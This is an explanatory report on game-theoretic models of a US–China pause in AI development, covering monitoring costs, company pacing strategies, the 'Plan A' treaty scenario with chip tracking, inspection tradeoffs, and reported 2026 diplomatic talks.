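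3. If monitoring would detect a breakout at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of detecting it within w months is 1 − exp(−mw). To reach 32%, mw must be 0.383. With 12 months to respond, m is 0.032, which means that detection would take 31 months on average.
4. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27m points for each country, which comes to 0.86 here. A joint pause is worth 1.5 points more to each country than a race, so both are willing to pay.

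A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, because a country that cheats gains only 0.7 points if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Keeping that chance below 10% would take six times as much monitoring, a burden of 5.2 points, which is more than three times what either country would accept.

Even with enough monitoring, the two countries might still race. If each expects the other to cheat, cheating is the best choice for both.

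### Why the time to respond shrinks

In Gan's model, both countries keep adding chips during the pause and use them to serve customers and do safety research. After two years, each has 16 times as much compute. A follower that cheated would then do its own research four times as fast (the square root of 16), so it would reach the frozen frontier sooner, even though the gap between the two countries' best models has not changed.

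With less time to respond, the countries need more frequent checks to keep the chance of detection at 32%, and the cost rises.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Net gain from the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

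Monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the countries could still deter a breakout, but neither would choose to pay for the monitoring.

The deadline for detecting any violation also has to get shorter as the pause goes on. An 11-month deadline would be adequate on the first day but useless a year later.

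### What changes the date

The table below shows how long the agreement could last if one thing in the example changed. The planned pause is 36 months.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
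| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's progress instead of 81% | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never holds |
| The leader would get 60% of the control after a race | 2.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and can verify it | 25.5 |

Closer rivals have less time to respond. If the follower is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterrence would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The countries would refuse to pay for that much monitoring at the original price, but at half the price they could at least begin a pause.

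If the two countries are exactly level, a country that cheats by breaking out of an agreement takes the lead at once. An agreement is then possible only if a small lead is harmless. If a decisive lead takes the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement lasts 12.4 months. If it takes only six months, the agreement never holds.

Shared safety research makes the joint pause less dangerous. In Gan's example, it reduces the chance of catastrophe during the pause from 10% to 6.8%. That makes keeping the agreement more attractive than cheating and increases what each country would pay for monitoring. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

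All these dates depend on numbers that Gan chose for illustration. No evidence shows how much either government values control over the future, or what adequate monitoring would cost. The risks in the game are also lower than those in Gan's simulation, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. With the simulation's risks, the leader would fear a race too much to restart, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone until six months of safety research had made racing less dangerous. The agreement would hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a race had only a 28% chance of catastrophe, a pause would be worth so little that the agreement would last about three days.

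The game also assumes that the follower wins something important by overtaking a paused leader. In the simulation, even if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. A breakout would therefore matter only if the follower could do something decisive with its temporary lead.

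The argument that the catch-up time shrinks is more convincing than any of the dates, but it depends on compute continuing to grow. Gan assumes that the two countries do not limit the number of new chips. If they did, the time to respond would shrink more slowly.

### When rivals hold back without a treaty

Fudenberg and Koh ask whether two companies would limit their own speed without an agreement. In their game, each company can develop AI at any speed from zero to a fixed maximum, while safety knowledge grows at a constant rate below that maximum. There is no danger as long as the most capable AI stays within what safety researchers can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could end both companies' profits forever.

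The outcome depends on four quantities:

- g, the speed of safety progress as a share of the maximum development speed
- α, the rate at which a company's profits grow with its own progress
- β, the rate at which its profits fall with its rival's progress
- the effective hazard, a single constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as unattractive as the actual, changing danger does

The companies can sustain pacing if the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and a race if it is at most (1 − g)α. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so these limits are 0.5 and 1.

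| Effective hazard | What the companies can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Pacing or racing, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 1 | Pacing only |

At low risk, a company earns more by racing forever than by pacing forever, so no threat from its rival can make it slow down. In the middle range, both companies would earn more if both paced, but neither can achieve that alone. In the example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. Above the upper limit, the risk is high enough that the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't. Faster safety progress and more patience about future profits both make pacing easier to sustain.

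Secrecy makes pacing harder. If companies can see each other's models only on release, six months after they are built, a company that stops pacing can race for six months before its rival notices. If safety advances at half the maximum speed, the company that races gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work, and it can keep that lead even if its rival starts racing too.

In the middle range, companies can therefore sustain pacing only if the delay before release is short enough. If the hazard in the example is constant, the longest delay that works under the formulas is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators, such as METR, follow their unreleased work.

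Longer release delays, one way the United States could slow down alone, would therefore make it harder for China to tell whether American companies were holding back.

### From companies to states

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Some features of the game suggest that states would find restraint easier than companies would. The companies count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster, while a government should also care about its citizens' deaths. And if a state cares mostly about its power relative to its rival, β is nearly as large as α. The lower limit then falls almost to zero, so states could sustain pacing even when the danger is small. But the upper limit stays the same, so they could still race.

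Other features make the comparison less encouraging. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study, a company that is ahead slows down or stops while its rival catches up, and then they advance together. But American leaders want to slow down only if they can stay ahead. States may also hide military AI for years, while a company eventually has to release a model to earn money from it. And states can copy each other, which the companies in the game cannot do.

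### Plan A

Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, describes year by year how a treaty might work. It is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China make an agreement in 2029 and raise the permitted level of AI together. They pause in 2035, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Without the agreement, the AI Futures Project would have expected superintelligence in 2030.

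*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, describes how the two countries would check on each other. They would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design or make them. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres. Finally, they would move the chips to licensed sites that the other country's auditors could inspect. The technology to monitor what the chips do there would take one or two years to develop.

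The paper estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a country that hid the other 1.5% and used them to build dangerous AI would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

That is far longer than Gan's 12 months, mainly because Gan's cheating state secretly uses its whole national programme. The formula for catch-up time implies that a follower using 1.5% of its compute would do its own research at about 12% of its former speed. In the earlier worked example, it would need about 26 months instead of 12 to catch up with a halted leader if it learned from the leader as easily as before, and about 20 years if it learned nothing from the leader.

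Plan A would also make AI research public. A hidden project could read that research, which could push the true figure towards the lower end. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports this openness because it would help people learn which developments are dangerous and stop them.

The plan allows compute to keep growing, which shortens the time to respond in Gan's model, but it would make that growth reversible. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country could hold switches that disable the other's new chips. They could also build data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without starting a world war. If this worked, a country that broke the agreement would lose most of the compute it had gained during the pause. This arrangement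 resembles deterrence by sabotage, except that both countries would agree to it in advance.

Monitoring would be cheap by this account. The first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

The lag also affects who would want such a deal. *Introducing Plan A* argues that China would accept because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. In the discussion *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one of the plan's authors concedes that this argument would be much weaker if China caught up, though the United States would then have more reason to agree. Each side's willingness also depends on the terms. Gan's pause preserves the leader's advantage, so a follower that expects a small share of control has little reason to honor the pause. Plan A offers China equality, but American leaders who want the largest possible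 lead may find that hard to accept.

*Introducing Plan A* describes the agreement as unlikely to last forever. It points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026. As chips and methods improve, ordinary laboratories may eventually be able to train dangerous AI, and inspectors could not find them all.

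### When inspection threatens security

Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources such as equipment and staff. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the greater obstacle is what inspectors learn. To confirm that a rival is keeping an agreement, a state may need to see so much that it could use the information to attack. If inspectors see less, the rival is safer but can cheat more easily. Sometimes no level of openness satisfies both sides, even when both would gain from fewer weapons.

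AI has a version of this problem. A list of every data centre is also a list of targets, and an inspector who can examine a training run may learn how to copy it. Inspecting the leader could therefore shorten the follower's catch-up time as well as reveal cheating. In Gan's example, each country's benefit at the start of the pause, net of monitoring, is 0.64 points. If openness reduced either country's security by more than that, the agreement would fail on the first day. A year later, a loss of 0.3 points would be enough.

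Some kinds of inspection reveal less than others. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres to count chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Devices built into the chips could later report their location remotely. These methods don't require anyone to see a model's weights, but they also don't show what the chips are computing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the conflict between transparency and security among the main challenges, along with the difficulty of proving that something like a secret project does not exist, but argues that verification may still be workable.

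### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit its development. Trump and Xi decided to start an official dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

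Trump and Xi met again in Washington in September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's summary, which announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general.) InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what information the countries would share. Such a channel could help governments respond to a suspected violation or clear up a false alarm, but it would not help them discover a secret project.

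Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence soon afterwards. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, it is a one-page voluntary pledge by the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. It calls for companies to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor, and put a board committee in charge. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The audits might reassure Americans about what the companies are doing, but China is not a party to the accord, and the audits give its government no access.

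Trump's position on working with China has shifted. In early October he rejected calls to cooperate with it on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). He also announced "joint guardrails".

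US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported the most specific result, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that the Chinese state news agency Xinhua described Xi's message more generally, as a call to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

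Neither government has announced any inspections, declarations of chips or limits on training as part of these talks. The promise about military decisions would be particularly hard to verify, because an inspector would have to see how a rival's armed forces give orders, and it would not slow AI development. Bessent said that it did not affect the competition between the two countries and that the United States had to stay ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The United States tightened its chip limits three days before the Shenzhen meeting. If those limits lengthen China's catch-up time, they would also give the United States longer to respond if China broke out of any future pause.
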